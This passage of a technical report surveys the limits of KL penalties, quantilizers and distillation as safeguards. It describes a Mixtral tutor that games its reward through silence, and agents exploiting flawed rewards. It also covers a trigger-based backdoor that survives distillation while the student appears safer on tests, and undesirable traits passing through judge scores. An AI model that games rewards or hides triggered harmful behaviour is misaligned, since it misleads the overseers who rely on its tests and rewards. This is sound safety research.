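Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1% because its training data doesn't rule the action out. A student that matches the model exactly, and so takes the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. Training the model makes the person's behaviour likely under the model, which keeps KL(person‖model) small. It doesn't guarantee that the person would do everything that is likely under the model.

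The main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that combines every computable hypothesis about the trusted person, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Once something unprecedented has happened, there is a policy that earns almost the highest reward possible according to the predictor while staying close to the predictor in KL divergence. The upper bound on that divergence depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward, the unprecedented event and one number related to the reward target and the history so far. It doesn't depend on how safe the person is or how long the student keeps acting.

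The proof pairs each hypothesis about the person with an altered copy. The copy makes the same predictions until the unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will start maximizing the reward. If the change adds 20 bits to the program, the copy starts with at least 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) of the original's weight. Data collected before the event can't change this ratio, because both make the same predictions until then. After the event, the predictor gives reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million. A student that switches to this behaviour has a total divergence from the predictor of at most 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

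More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the simplest unprecedented event still to come becomes harder to describe, but only extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

In the calculation for Go, every move in a trick stays unlikely. But a language model predicts each token from the text so far, so once a strange pattern has started, its continuation becomes likely. Most of the divergence then comes from the pattern's first few tokens.

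Cohen and colleagues found this effect in an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The student played a tutor in a written conversation of 256 tokens. Mixtral wrote the pupil's replies and served as the reference model. A separate program rewarded the tutor according to how positive the pupil's replies sounded. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because it either stopped the tutor from learning or became too small to matter once the tutor found a rewarding strategy. The researchers therefore gave the tutor a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

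The tutor learned to say nothing. The pupil then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The tutor used most of its budget to start this pattern and needed little to continue it. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat tutor's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat tutor's 89% of the time.

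With a budget of 10 nats, a student can always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real tutors would keep answering a pupil with silence, but they didn't measure this in Mixtral's training data. The experiment supports a narrower part of the argument, that a student can amplify a simple pattern to which the reference model gives some probability while staying close to that model, because silence isn't a sophisticated plan to maximize reward of the kind the theorem describes.

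It also shows why the average KL divergence per token can mislead. When conversations were longer but the total KL budget stayed the same, the average fell, but empty replies were just as common with a budget of 10 nats and more common with a budget of 20.

Their proposed alternative is a more cautious reference model. It considers several plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. In this example, there are two hypotheses of equal weight:

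| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Ordinary prediction | Cautious prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |

The cautious predictions add up to only 90%, and in the remaining 10% of cases the model requests a person's help. If the true hypothesis is among those considered, the cautious model gives no action a higher probability than the person would. A student within a given KL budget of the cautious model is then also within that budget of the person. For example, if the first hypothesis is true, the student can no longer take action C.

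An earlier proof shows that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute this kind of caution for a real language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, though they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. Staying this close to human behaviour would also limit how far a student could surpass people.

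### Limiting every action instead of the average

A KL budget limits an average, so a student can use most of it on one very unlikely action, whereas a quantilizer limits each action separately. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's possible actions by measured reward and chooses at random from the top share q, keeping the reference model's relative probabilities. At q = 1 it simply imitates the reference model, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that the reference model might take.

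A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the reference model causes 1 unit of some harm on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore causes at most 100. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats. A student limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could take a one-in-a-million action of the reference model 38% of the time, while the quantilizer would take it at most once in 10,000 times.

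*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizers have the best worst-case guarantee when the measured reward can only overstate true performance. If the reward can also understate performance, pure imitation or pure reward maximization may have a better guarantee. A student that picks the action with the highest weighted sum of reward and imitation has no worst-case guarantee when actions are continuous, because every exact action has zero probability under the demonstrations.

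Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Students trained only on these rewards exploited them every time. A car stayed high on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, a one-legged robot leaned forward and fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations avoided the worst exploitation and performed better on all three tasks.

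For the robot, imitating only the top 1% of demonstrations worked much better than imitating all of them, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation with the car and in pinball. The guarantee applied only in pinball. Selecting the top demonstrations also leaves fewer to learn from.

Even an exact quantilizer limits harm without ensuring a benefit. Kwa and colleagues studied choosing answers above a reward threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. If the reward's errors are independent of the true value and have a much heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value falls back to that of the reference model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the problems of finding a trusted distribution of actions and of choosing q. A smaller q can seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails.

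Repeated choices also weaken the limit. A student that quantilizes each of ten steps separately at q = 0.1 can make a given ten-step sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as the teacher would. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

A penalty can approximate a quantilizer by using Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence:

D_a(π‖π_T) = log(Σ π(x)ᵃ·π_T(x)¹⁻ᵃ)/(a − 1)

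As a approaches 1, this divergence becomes the KL divergence. As a grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, over all actions, of the student's probability to the reference model's. Raising a therefore gives more weight to the most extreme departure from the reference model. For the student that takes a one-in-a-million action 38% of the time, the divergence is 4.6 at a = 1, 11.9 at a = 2 and 12.8 in the limit.

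*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that maximizing the reward with the limiting penalty gives a quantilizer. It also describes a problem with imitation that affects any such penalty. Suppose a program can solve Sudoku puzzles but can't solve them the way a person does. A model trained to imitate a person's steps will rarely reach a solution, so a quantilizer based on that model will usually fail unless q is tiny. A looser penalty lets the program solve the puzzle, but gives little assurance that it will do so the way a person does.

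### Copying the teacher's mistakes

All of these safeguards use imitation to correct errors in the reward. In distillation, imitation is the whole objective, so the teacher's own errors matter most. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) looked for what they call teacher hacking, where a student gets closer to its teacher while moving further from what the teacher was supposed to represent.

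In practice, nobody can measure the distance to ideal behaviour, so the experiment used a 3-billion-parameter language model to stand in for the ideal. A teacher of 800 million parameters and a student of 250 million were first trained on 25,000 of its news summaries. The student then trained to match the teacher's probabilities on 200,000 other prompts, making 50 passes through the data.

With a fixed set of teacher answers, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the standard first fell and then rose. The student also matched the teacher better on prompts it hadn't trained on, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the rise. It had learned details of the teacher's behaviour that the standard didn't share.

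Teacher hacking didn't appear when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for each pass, or when training stopped after one to three passes. For the same total number of answers, the damage was greater with five answers to each of 40,000 prompts than with one answer to each of 200,000. Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the truth. With fresh answers, the student's distance from the teacher fell along a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but with fixed answers it departed from a straight line when teacher hacking occurred.

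On-policy distillation avoided the problem in these tests because it uses new answers from the student. But even with new answers, a student that copies its teacher perfectly also copies all of its errors, which could include a failure to recognize wasted turns, as with the agents' teacher described earlier.

Someone can also plant an error deliberately. In an experiment Song and Zheng describe, a teacher behaved harmfully whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger. A clean student learned this behaviour through distillation on prompts that included the trigger. It also became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so it would have looked safer on ordinary safety tests. Limiting the size of the teacher's token scores delayed the transfer in some trials, but the student still learned the behaviour with longer training. The attack needed both a compromised teacher and poisoned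 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary distillation creates such behaviour.

### Traits that pass through scores alone

A student can pick up a teacher's trait even if it never sees the teacher's text and its own answers are unrelated to the trait. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen students write lists of invented words or numbers. A frozen judge scored each list, and the students trained with GRPO in groups of eight attempts. A KL penalty kept each student close to its starting version.

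The judge was usually the same model as the student, except that a prompt or extra training had given it a favourite animal. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list. In this report's terms, that is an imitation reward given once per answer. The rules excluded lists that contained the animals' names, and the number lists couldn't contain any words.

Training changes a student in many ways unrelated to animals. To isolate the trait, Kim and Choi paired each run with another that used the same starting student and prompts but a judge with a different favourite animal. They then compared how much more likely each student had become to name one animal rather than the other.

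They planned 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, but excluded two because the student produced too few valid lists. The judge's preference reached the student in 17 of the remaining 46, including six with number lists, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. The effects in those 17 were small, with the relative odds of the two animals' names differing by about 2% to 18% between the paired students. Sampled answers shifted in only two combinations, and neither result was firm after correction for the number of tests.

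The preference passed to the student through scores that reflected incidental features of the lists. Judges slightly favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, or numbers that were larger or smaller on average. Making those lists more likely also changed the student's other probabilities, sometimes including the probability of naming the animal. A separate test supports this account. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi removed the difference between the two judges' scores and kept what the scores had in common. The students changed just as much overall, but the preference no longer transferred.

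A student can pick up a trait while moving very little from the reference model, so the KL penalty didn't prevent the transfer. Judges with different favourites differed by only 0.4% to 4% of their total effect on the students' training signal. A penalty strong enough to block such a small change would also block most of what the student was supposed to learn.

Changing the judge worked better. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination where the judge came from the other model family, or in 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, some of which came from the student's own family. These judges' scores also reflected their favourite animals, but they favoured different lists, which didn't move the student's preference in the same direction.

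The experimenters then replaced the animals with traits a developer would not want, using judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The students still wrote only meaningless words or numbers. After 80 training steps, the trait had clearly shifted in six of twelve combinations, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. In three combinations, all with Qwen students, the student's choices when describing its own manner moved towards the judge's preference at some point in training, by at most one percentage point.

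These results come from students with 1 to 2 billion parameters and from judges that score text by its probability. Many judges instead grade an answer or pick the better of two, and their scores may carry less of this incidental information. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference in two combinations, so hiding the exact scores wouldn't be enough to stop the transfer.

Kim and Choi propose checking a judge before training. The judge scores a sample of the student's answers under opposite traits, and the check measures whether the differences in score would push the student towards either trait. For the unwanted traits, the check correctly predicted which three combinations would show no transfer and which way the other nine would first move. Two of those nine reversed direction during training, so the check didn't reliably predict where they ended up. It also covers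 only the traits that someone thinks to test.
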